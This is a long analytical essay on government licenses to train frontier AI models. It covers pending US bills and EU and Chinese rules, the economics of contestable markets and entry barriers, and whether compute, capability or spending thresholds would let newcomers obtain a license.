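# Licenses to train frontier AI: entry criteria, allocation and whether newcomers could get in

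## What a license to train frontier AI would be, and where the law stands

A license to train frontier AI would be a government permit that a developer needs before it can lawfully train a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. To train a model, the developer runs enormous quantities of data through it on thousands of specialized chips and adjusts its numbers, which start out random, until it can write software or solve mathematical problems. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, a company may do this without permission.

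Supporters of licensing think that some dangers arise during training, so rules for the finished product come too late. The usual objection is that a license protects whoever already holds one. Both could be true. Whether a new company, a university or a public laboratory could get in would depend on how many licenses a government grants, to whom, for how long, and on what grounds it revokes them. As of December 2026, no country appears to run a full licensing regime for training frontier AI. There are proposals, most of them American, and a smaller body of enacted law that stops short of licensing.

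### How a license differs from weaker rules

People use the word "license" loosely. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a licensing system as one in which developers register with a government body, which then requires certain practices of them. Registration alone is much weaker, because the developer only tells the government who it is and what it is training, and the government cannot refuse permission.

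A disclosure duty requires a company to publish or hand over information, such as test results or accident reports. A company that breaks the duty may pay a fine, but its training remains lawful. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported a Senate measure of this type, which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would enforce. Certification means that an auditor or standards body vouches for a firm or product. A firm without the certificate can keep trading unless a statute makes the certificate compulsory, in which case it functions as a license.

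Approval of a single release is closer to a license, since the developer needs the government's permission, but that permission covers only one finished model. This difference can help or hurt a newcomer. A firm seeking approval has a model that officials can test, whereas a firm seeking a license to train has only its plans, staff, security arrangements and record, and an established developer will have a longer record. But a firm that needs approval only at the end may spend heavily on training and then be refused. Nobody has run either system for frontier models long enough to show which effect matters more.

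If the regulator does nothing, a developer that needs a license cannot proceed, while a developer subject only to a power to block can. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework at the permissive end. Developers would have to submit each model before release to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, but CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed a deadline the developer could release the model anyway. The institute objects that this requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up. A licensing office with too few staff would instead keep new applicants waiting while the firms that already held licenses went on training.

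### What a government could license

A government could license the developer, the training run, the data center or the deployed model. A license for the developer would resemble a bank charter, in that officials would vet the firm once and supervise it afterwards. A license for the training run would be more like a building permit, because the developer would have to apply again for each run.

Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, arranges the possibilities by the stages of a model's life cycle: assembling the hardware, training, and deployment. The law could require one license before any work starts, with conditions that last through deployment. It could require separate licenses for the owner of the chips, the developer, and the firm that offers the model to users. Or it could require a license only for deployment, conditional on how the developer had trained the model. In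 Smith's example of the second option, Microsoft would need a license for the data centers used for training, and OpenAI would apply for a development license to train a model in one of them, then apply again to deploy it.

Smith doubts that rules for deployment alone would be enough, because a foreign state could steal a model during training if the data center is badly secured, and no check at the point of sale would help. This is a good argument for security conditions on data centers and training, but less clearly one for vetting the developer's whole business.

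Licensing the data center could have the side effect of making entry harder for newcomers. Many AI companies rent chips from Microsoft, Google or Amazon, or form partnerships with them, and those three also build their own models. A newcomer without its own hardware would need space in a licensed data center as well as its own license, and the data center's owner might be a competitor.

The fullest scheme on paper comes from a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligent AI. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licenses:

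- A training license, for developers whose models would take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in training measures a model's training compute. Applicants would submit detailed plans for managing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down.
- A compute license, for cloud providers and data centers that run above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Holders would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
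- An application license, for firms that build products on a licensed model. They would declare the purpose and the sector, and approval would be automatic where the product was substantially similar to one already licensed and added no significant capability.

The first two numbers are oddly matched. A data center running at exactly 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100s, a standard AI chip in 2023, reach that rate at their peak. So the compute license would, on its face, cover a fair number of university clusters that are too slow to train a frontier model in any useful length of time. Their operators would face paperwork and perhaps fees.

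ControlAI would give these powers to an independent agency developed from the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. A bipartisan commission would lead the agency, and fees from the regulated firms might fund it. Smith considers the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency, finds that none is clearly suitable, and thinks speed may be the most important attribute of whichever body is chosen.

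### How the idea reached Congress

The AI industry brought licensing into American politics. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke the licenses. Later that month Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which called for licenses both for highly capable models and for the data centers that run them. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, called for safety standards first, then registration and reporting so that officials could see what developers were doing, and then some means of enforcement. Licensing was one option for enforcement.

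In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a framework that, as Smith notes, advocated licensing for advanced models. Two years later they introduced a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would set up an evaluation program in the Energy Department instead of licensing. According to the text on congress.wiki, nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying with their obligations under the program, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. A developer could still start training without permission, because the prohibition applies to deployment.

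### The position in December 2026

Congress has not required a license to train frontier AI and has passed no general law on frontier models. California's disclosure law, SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it does not require anyone to get permission to train.

One pending bill comes close to creating a license to train. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House) in September 2026. It would prohibit superintelligence outright and pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the threshold for advanced AI is 10²⁵ operations, and that after the pause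 any company that builds or sells such systems would need a charter from the department. The charter would license the developer, while two further controls would apply to the model. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), firms would submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that the department could move the threshold as technology advances, and would have complete access to a developer's digital and physical infrastructure.

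It is uncertain how much a charter would permit. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Read literally, that might cover the best models already on sale. A charter would then add only the right to train models above 10²⁵ operations that fall short of this definition, and the same limit would apply to newcomers and incumbents.

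The other main proposals contain no license to train. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July, relies on audits and reporting. The sponsors' summary, reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), lists model cards (short public descriptions of a model and its tests), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. The duties grow with the size of the developer, and coverage depends on how much a company spends on AI research and development. Franklin says the bill concerns only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. A start-up would therefore begin outside the law and come under it as it grew, so the bill would do little to hinder entry.

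In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the terms. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The reported terms include no power to block training. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over the extent of the government's power and who would run the tests.

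Other bills are narrower. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes one that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The bill would not give the department a say over who may build models.

In the most recent proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines legislation around five principles. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes them. Companies would assess the risks every time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organizations licensed by the government, would test the models. Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's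 access. A "speed limit", perhaps a waiting period, would keep a much stronger new model from immediately helping to build its successors. Finally, legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

This outline would license only the testers. But it covers an earlier stage than the Senate draft, because the government could block internal training as well as commercial release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own draft bill, a month earlier, referred to blocking a release that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The November test, an "unacceptable risk to the public", is much looser. A mandatory assessment at the start of training, combined with a power to stop the run, is close to a license, although the developer may begin unless someone objects.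 The fifth principle could come even closer, because a government that limits how fast the whole industry advances may have to ration progress by deciding whose model takes the next step.

The proposals also differ on state law. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act aims for uniform national standards. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states may exceed, a view that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also would not let compliance shield a company from lawsuits. With a federal floor, a newcomer could meet the federal rules and still face stricter ones in California.

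None of these bills is near enactment. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, which improves the odds somewhat. But any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A political scientist whom Stanton interviewed expects President Trump to veto any regulation that passes.

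The EU and China have gone further than the US federal government in regulating AI, but neither requires a license to train a model. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, evaluate their models and reduce serious risks. Providers must also report serious incidents, though LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of that duty legally uncertain. The Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. China's 2023 interim measures require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities before a company offers certain generative AI services to the public. In practice, this works like approval of a release. The measures exempt models that the developer does not offer to the public.

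| Measure | Status | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced | Charter and development plan | Final approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced | No permission | Audits and reports, no permission |
| Senate draft | In negotiation | No permission | Government may block |
| Amodei's outline | Published essay | Risk assessment; government may block | Testing; government may block |
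| EU AI Act | In force | Notice to the Commission | Evaluation, no permission |
| China's 2023 measures | In force | No permission | Assessment and filing for public services |

### Five choices for a licensing law

A legislature that wanted a license to train would have to settle five things. First, it would need entry criteria, which set out what an applicant must show. Second, it would have to choose between open-ended licensing, where everyone who meets the criteria gets a license, and a cap, a legal limit on the number of licenses that holds however many applicants qualify. Third, if it chose a cap, it would have to decide how the government allocates the licenses, which could be by favoring firms already active, picking the applicants it thinks best, drawing lots or holding an auction. Fourth, it would have to decide whether a license lasts for one training run, for a term of years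 or indefinitely. Fifth, it would have to set the grounds for withdrawing a license and decide what happens to the models its holder has already trained.

ControlAI's scheme addresses the first question with its risk plans and shutdown procedures, and partly addresses the last by giving a board the power to order a dangerous model shut down. It sets no cap on the number of licenses, no rule for choosing among applicants and no license term, and it leaves unclear whether a developer's second training run needs a second license. A law written that way would be formally open-ended, but the number of newcomers it admitted would depend on the cost of meeting the criteria and on whether anyone outside the present group of developers could also pay for the training.

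## What it means for a licensed market to be contestable

An open-ended licensing law might not attract newcomers, but that might do little harm if licensed firms behaved as though a newcomer could arrive at any moment. Contestability is the economic term for the degree to which a credible threat of entry constrains incumbents. William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig set out the theory in a 1982 book, and it is one of the most optimistic accounts in economics of a market with very few firms.

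### The conditions, and how frontier training fails them

*Contestable Markets* (Baumol 1982) defines a contestable market as one where "entry is absolutely free, and exit is absolutely costless". Entry is free, even if it is expensive, when an entrant can use the same production methods as the incumbent and customers think its product is just as good. Exit is costless when a firm can leave and recover what it spent on getting in, apart from ordinary wear on its equipment. The entrant must also be able to profit at the incumbent's current prices, so it has to enter, sell and leave before the incumbent cuts them.

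When all this holds, the threat of entry limits even a monopolist to a normal profit. If it charges more than its costs, another firm can set up with the same methods, undercut it slightly, take its customers and sell the equipment once the incumbent retaliates. Baumol calls this hit-and-run entry. With two or more sellers, the price must fall to marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, so on this theory two licensees could serve customers as well as a thousand.

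Frontier training meets none of the conditions. Leading developers keep their best training methods secret, so a newcomer does not start with the same technology. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, a 2025 paper, models an incumbent that chooses how openly to share its technology. By sharing little enough, the incumbent can make entry unprofitable while still charging a monopoly price. If it kept rivals out with a low price instead, its customers would pay less.

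Much of the spending is also a sunk cost, which the firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Stiglitz (1987), in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition*, points out that an airline can resell its aircraft but not what it spent on advertising or on working out its routes. Similarly, an AI firm can resell its chips but cannot recover what it spent on electricity, computing time and staff salaries for a training run. The finished model may be worth little if competitors have a better one.

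A newcomer's training run can take months, while an incumbent can cut its prices in an afternoon. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the price of using the cheapest class of models has halved every 1.1 years. At that rate, a firm that took two years to enter would find prices at about 28 percent of their level when it started. Du finds no steady fall for flagship models, which somewhat helps a newcomer at the frontier. A license requirement would delay entry further in either case.

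Economists objected to these conditions as soon as the book appeared. Michael Spence and William Brock doubted that firms share the same technology, that entrants have no sunk costs, and that incumbents react more slowly than entrants (Amavilah 2012, *Baumol, Panzar, and Willig's Theory of Contestable Markets and Industry Structure*). Baumol had conceded that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable, but he guessed that a market close to the conditions would end up with roughly the efficient number and size of firms. Stiglitz's paper gives reasons to doubt that near-contestability brings much benefit.

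Stiglitz imagines two firms that could make an identical product at the same unit cost. One is already selling, and the other would have to spend an unrecoverable sum, ε, to enter. If it enters, the two undercut each other until the price equals unit cost, so neither profits from its sales and the entrant loses ε. The second firm foresees this and stays out, and the incumbent keeps charging the monopoly price. The argument holds for any ε above zero, however small.

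A market is not much more contestable if the investment wears out quickly. In another of Stiglitz's models, the incumbent builds a new plant before the old one wears out, just early enough that a rival never has a good time to enter. Customers still pay the monopoly price, and the threat of entry only makes the incumbent waste money on spare plants. Frontier developers also replace their models long before the models stop working, although competition among existing developers would explain that too.

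The one-dollar result depends on intense price competition between identical products, and AI models are not identical. *State of AI*, a January 2026 study of usage on OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many companies' models, found that customers with high-stakes work keep paying for expensive proprietary models when far cheaper ones are available. A newcomer with a distinctive model could therefore hope for some profit after entering. Laboratory evidence is also less stark than Stiglitz's theory. *Market Contestability in the Presence of Sunk (Entry) Costs* (Coursey, Isaac and colleagues, 1984) tested experimental markets with moderate sunk costs and found weaker support for the strong form of contestability, with a wide variety of outcomes.

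Part of the theory might still hold if entrants can use long-term contracts. If an entrant signs up customers before it sinks its money, the incumbent cannot win them back with a sudden price cut. Stefanadis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, therefore treats the cost of arranging such contracts as the crucial test. That cost looks high for frontier AI, because the customer would be committing to a model that does not exist, from a company that might never get permission to train it.

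A safety regulator would not want perfect contestability, because a firm that can leave the market without loss has less to fear from an accident or a revoked license. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) also warns that competition could push developers to release unsafe models quickly. A licensing law would have to aim for a more modest goal, a market in which a serious newcomer has a fair chance of getting in and incumbents know it.

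### Open in law, open in practice

When people argue about whether a market is "open", they may be asking whether the law allows entry, whether incumbents feel threatened by it, whether new firms actually enter, or whether the leading firms change. A market can meet any of the first three conditions without meeting the next.

An American university could lawfully start training a frontier model tomorrow, but incumbents are very unlikely to set their prices with that in mind. In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer claimed that no significant barriers protected Google or OpenAI. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* replied that barriers were significant for the most advanced models.

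Later evidence supports both sides. Du reports that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years in the market for using language models. That is equivalent to a move from about two equal-sized firms to nearly five. But *State of AI* finds that openly available models mainly take the cheap, high-volume work, while proprietary developers keep the most valuable tasks. A license to train frontier models would apply at the top of the market, where the threat of entry is weaker.

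A credible threat of entry can also discipline incumbents without anyone entering. In Baumol's theory, incumbents keep newcomers out by giving customers what competition would have given them, so a long history without entry may be a sign "of virtue, not of vice". A licensing office that received no applications would also have to look at prices and profits to tell whether the incumbents were behaving well or everyone else had given up.

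In manufacturing, many firms can enter an industry without displacing its leaders. *Barriers to Entry* (Carlton, 2005) summarizes studies in which about 40 percent of the firms in an industry had entered within the previous five years. The entrants were typically small, however, and industries grew mainly through their mature firms. A regime that licensed several small AI developers might likewise leave the same companies at the frontier.

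Finally, the leading firms can change places without any newcomer entering the market. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2025 OpenAI's share of company spending on language models fell from 50 to 27 percent, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent and Google's from 7 to 21 percent. Anthropic replaced OpenAI as the leader, but the three firms' combined share rose from 69 to 88 percent. If they had been the only licensees, a regulator could have cited these shifts as evidence of fierce competition even though the market was closing.

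Contestability also depends on whether customers switch providers. Only 11 percent of the teams in the same figures had changed provider in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already used. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) studies OpenRouter's customers, who can switch easily, and describes them as the group among whom an entrant gains share. Large companies that have tested a model and built it into their systems probably move more slowly. A newcomer with a license might therefore win software developers first and wait years for corporate customers.

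### When a cost counts as a barrier

Suppose a licensing law requires every developer to spend $1 billion on protecting its models from theft, and the incumbents have already done so. They will say the rule treats everyone alike, while a newcomer will say it keeps newcomers out. Economists have two definitions of a barrier to entry, and each supports one side. *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) contrasts the two.

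George Stigler defined a barrier to entry as a cost that entrants must bear and incumbents do not. The security rule is not a barrier by this definition, because incumbents also paid to meet it. It would be one if the law exempted incumbents because they entered first, or if the government had paid for their security. Joe Bain measured barriers by how far established firms can hold prices above the lowest average cost in the long run without attracting entry. By this measure, the rule is a barrier if it lets incumbents charge more before a newcomer finds entry worthwhile, regardless of who paid what in the past.

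Schmalensee shows the difference with a small model. One firm is in the market, and each potential entrant must sink a cost F to join it. Demand is Q = 1 − P, production costs nothing, and each firm chooses its output taking the others' output as given. If N firms enter, each earns 1/(N + 2)² before paying F, so N firms will enter only if F is below that figure, regardless of what the incumbent has spent in the past.

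The model can be scaled so that an unchallenged monopolist earns $25 billion. Two firms will then enter if entry costs each of them less than $6.25 billion, and only one will enter if it costs between $6.25 billion and about $11.1 billion. If entry cost $5.5 billion before the security rule, the extra $1 billion would reduce the number of entrants from two to one and raise the price by a third. If entry had cost $5 billion, the rule would change neither. A uniform requirement can therefore shut out a newcomer, depending on how close entry already was to being unprofitable.

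Bain's definition is more useful for judging a license, and US courts generally use something like it, according to a submission by the FTC (2005). A rule that creates a barrier can still be a good one, since preventing the theft of a dangerous model may well be worth losing an entrant. But the fact that incumbents paid the same costs does little to show that nothing is lost.

Stigler's definition gives an even odder result when the government limits the number of licenses. Carlton discusses Stigler's own example, in which the government creates 100 licenses and sells them on an open market. Anyone can buy one at the going price and every firm earns a normal return, so under Stigler's definition there is no barrier to entry. Carlton thinks this mangles the English language, and his objection seems fair.

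New York's taxi medallions were a license of this kind. According to the Mercatus Center's *Taxicab Cartels Restrict Entry into Market at the Expense of Consumers*, a 1937 law limited the number to 16,900, and only 12,187 medallion cabs were operating in 2004. Medallions returned about 15.5 percent a year over some eight decades. A driver who bought one faced no barrier in Stigler's sense, because an existing owner gave up the same sum by not selling. But a newcomer could still put a cab on the road only by taking over someone else's medallion.

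Carlton mainly objects that both definitions leave out time. Entry can take many years to erode profits, and an applicant for a license has to pay its staff in the meantime.

### What an application is worth

A firm deciding whether to apply can make a rough calculation. On average it gains:

p × W / (1 + r)^T − C

Here p is the chance of getting a license, and W is the value of holding one, minus the cost of building the model and the business. T is the wait for the license, in years, and r is the discount rate, the annual return the firm could expect on other investments of similar risk. C is what the firm spends on preparing and cannot recover if it is refused a license.

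Take some invented but not absurd numbers. A license is worth $10 billion, preparing costs $2 billion, and the discount rate is 15 percent.

| Chance of a license | Delay | Average gain from applying |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | about +$1.8 billion |
| 25% | 2 years | about −$0.1 billion |
| 50% | 5 years | about +$0.5 billion |

For an applicant, halving the chance of success is equivalent to a nonrefundable fee of about $1.9 billion, and three more years of waiting are equivalent to a fee of about $1.3 billion. The applicant bears these losses even if the law sets no such fee, and the government collects nothing from them. To break even, the applicant needs at least a 26 percent chance of success with a two-year delay and 40 percent with a five-year delay.

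These figures probably understate the harm of long delays because they hold C and W fixed. A waiting firm has to keep its researchers, and its plans go out of date while licensed rivals train new models. An incumbent has already spent its C and earns money during the wait. W also depends on how many other firms get in. A cap on licenses would make each one more valuable but harder to get, and firms would then compete for licenses instead of customers.

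Uncertainty about W adds a further cost, because a firm that commits now gives up the chance to wait and learn more. Pindyck (2009), in *Sunk Costs and Risk-Based Barriers to Entry*, calculates this cost for a market where demand will soon rise or fall with equal probability. If the highest price any buyer would pay could go up or down by half, and the discount rate is 10 percent, his formula implies that a firm should treat each dollar of sunk cost as about $1.67. At that rate, the $2 billion of preparation would count as $3.3 billion, and the best case in the table would fall from $1.8 billion to about $0.4 billion. The comparison is loose because Pindyck's firms can enter whenever they like. If licenses might run out, waiting is worth less, and an applicant may have to commit before learning more.

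The effect can be large in ordinary industries. In a model of copper mining by Avinash Dixit and Pindyck, which Carlton cites, new producers would enter once the price passed $0.88 if there were no uncertainty, but uncertainty makes them wait until it reaches $1.35. Existing producers would otherwise leave at $0.79, but uncertainty keeps them in the market until the price falls to $0.55. A licensed market could therefore have high profits and no applicants for years, even if everyone followed the rules.

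A regulator could improve the newcomer's odds without lowering its standards by making its criteria clear. Suppose a quarter of the potential applicants are good enough, but the criteria are too vague for any of them to tell whether it qualifies. Each puts its chance of passing at 25 percent and expects a small loss, so none applies. If the criteria were clear, the qualified firms would know they would pass, and each could expect to gain about $5.6 billion after a two-year wait, while the others would save their $2 billion.

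Where clear criteria are impossible, an early ruling would still remove some of the risk for applicants. If a firm could spend $200 million on a preliminary application and commit the other $1.8 billion only after approval, it would gain about $1.2 billion on average, even with a 25 percent chance of approval and a two-year delay. This figure does not discount the later spending. The approval would have to bind the regulator, though, or the firm would still risk losing the $1.8 billion.

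## Who needs a license, and what an applicant must show

A licensing law would determine who needs a license by setting a trigger, which could depend on how much computation a training run uses, what the model can do, or the size of the developer. Every developer the trigger covers would have to meet the entry criteria. Strict criteria would do newcomers little harm if the trigger covered only the largest companies, but a university laboratory might be unable to meet even mild ones.

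### Compute, capability or company size

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, and ControlAI would require a training license above the same figure. California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, as LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out. A training license more or less requires a trigger that can be estimated in advance, since a company has to know before it starts whether training would be illegal.

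By June 2025 developers had announced more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Longterm Wiki, which relays figures from the research group Epoch AI. The lower line therefore already covers many models besides those at the frontier. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that the same line in the bill Anthropic drafted in the fall of 2026 would eventually cover far smaller start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Anthropic has promised to revise the draft, but *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this to pressure from safety advocates, who thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

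Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include computation used to produce synthetic training data, to repeat part of a run that crashed, or to try an experimental technique that achieved nothing. Inexperienced newcomers will probably waste more computation, so a rule that counts the waste would push them over the threshold sooner. Companies would also arrange their compute accounting to stay below the threshold. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who held workshops on the subject in 2023, compare this with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into small ones.

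Ball and Ramakrishnan's larger objection is that training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Training it almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its strength came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and is rewarded for good answers, and from using extra computing time to answer each question.

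A capability trigger would cover such a model directly. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 had one in its May 2024 version, which, according to LawAI, covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP or that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 10²⁶ model of 2024. The final version dropped the second test and added a cost threshold of $100 million, so a model had to exceed both the cost and compute thresholds. The May version would have covered more small developers as training improved, while the final version would have exempted more of them as computing got cheaper. The EU's law also has a capability test, which lets the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP on evidence such as its benchmark scores and number of users.

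Capability works badly, though, as the main trigger for a license to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous abilities are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. A developer might therefore break the law before discovering that it needed a license, and it would also have a good reason not to look for such abilities.

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, avoids some of this trouble. Developers can track it during the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and a regulator could use such a limit to decide who needs a license. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but takes no account of the reinforcement learning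 that follows. Models with similar loss can therefore differ widely in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A developer could also cheat by raising a model's loss without making it much less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z, and such a model would presumably have a higher loss on ordinary text.

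Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to this year. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. Companies change more slowly than models do, so legislators would not have to revise the spending threshold as often. Because planned spending counts, a start-up that had raised several billion dollars would need a license in its first year, before it had trained anything. A university would almost never need one.

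A trigger based on spending has the opposite weakness from one based on capability, since it misses a small firm that has found a better method. In September 2026 the start-up Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about one-fiftieth of the computation. The run used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, around half as much as GPT-3, and cost roughly $0.5 million. Magic then scaled up tenfold, for about $4 million, and beat every publicly available open base model at predicting text. That larger run would have needed about six times as much computation to reach a 10²⁵ FLOP trigger and 60 times as much to reach a 10²⁶ one.

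The most workable rule is probably to require a license for training runs above a compute or spending threshold that developers can check in advance, and to let the regulator designate unusually capable models that fall below it. The designation could apply only to the developer's next run, so that no one would be retroactively in breach.

### How cheaper training moves the line

If a capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP to reach today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year as algorithms and data improve, it will take 10²⁶ FLOP after log 10 / log g years. If g is 3, a common older estimate, that is about 2.1 years.

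The latest estimates are mostly higher. In February 2026 Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* put the fall at about tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The essay acknowledges that the data are poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found two- to sixfold. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers only the model that has reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, which is the measure that matters for a follower.

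| Yearly fall in required compute | From 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ FLOP | From 10²⁷ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50× | 7 months | 14 months |

Epoch AI's estimate may already be low. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The newer models may also have used more computation, so efficiency is not necessarily improving seven times faster, but there is little sign of a slowdown.

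If the compute threshold for a license stayed at 10²⁶ and the compute needed to match a given model fell tenfold a year, a follower could match today's best model in about a year without a license. The leaders would still need licenses, because the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year. Newcomers would benefit, since they could build a business below the threshold and apply for a license once they had customers and a record. The regulator would be worse off, because a model that needed a license in 2026 would be just as dangerous in 2028, when it could be trained without one. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that control through compute would probably fail altogether if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

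If a license were required above a fixed level of capability, the rule would continue to cover dangerous models as training became more efficient, but it would also cover smaller and smaller developers. Magic's larger run implies a cost of roughly $2.5 million for 10²⁴ FLOP, so a 10²⁷ FLOP run would cost about $2.5 billion. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, after three years the same capability would take 10²⁴ FLOP and cost $2.5 million, even if chips got no cheaper. A license designed for companies that spend billions would then apply to a firm with a few dozen employees.

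Small developers may not gain this much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured improvement comes from a few innovations that help more at larger scale. In one of the paper's comparisons, which Epoch AI works through, modern models were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Corrected for scale, the paper's results imply improvement of about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP, which would lengthen the time in the first column of the table to almost three years. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this is a long extrapolation. They also leave out better data and training on the outputs of a stronger model, both of which help followers.

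A legislature could instead let the threshold rise with the frontier. Toner and Fist thought a moving definition more feasible than one based on a fixed level of risk. A law might, for example, cover any run that uses more than a tenth of the computation of the largest run so far. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and training efficiency improves tenfold a year, developers could match today's best model without a license after about seven months. That would leave newcomers plenty of room. But such a law could be justified only if the main danger came from unfamiliar models and seven months were long enough to find out what a new model could do.

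### Plans, tests, people and money

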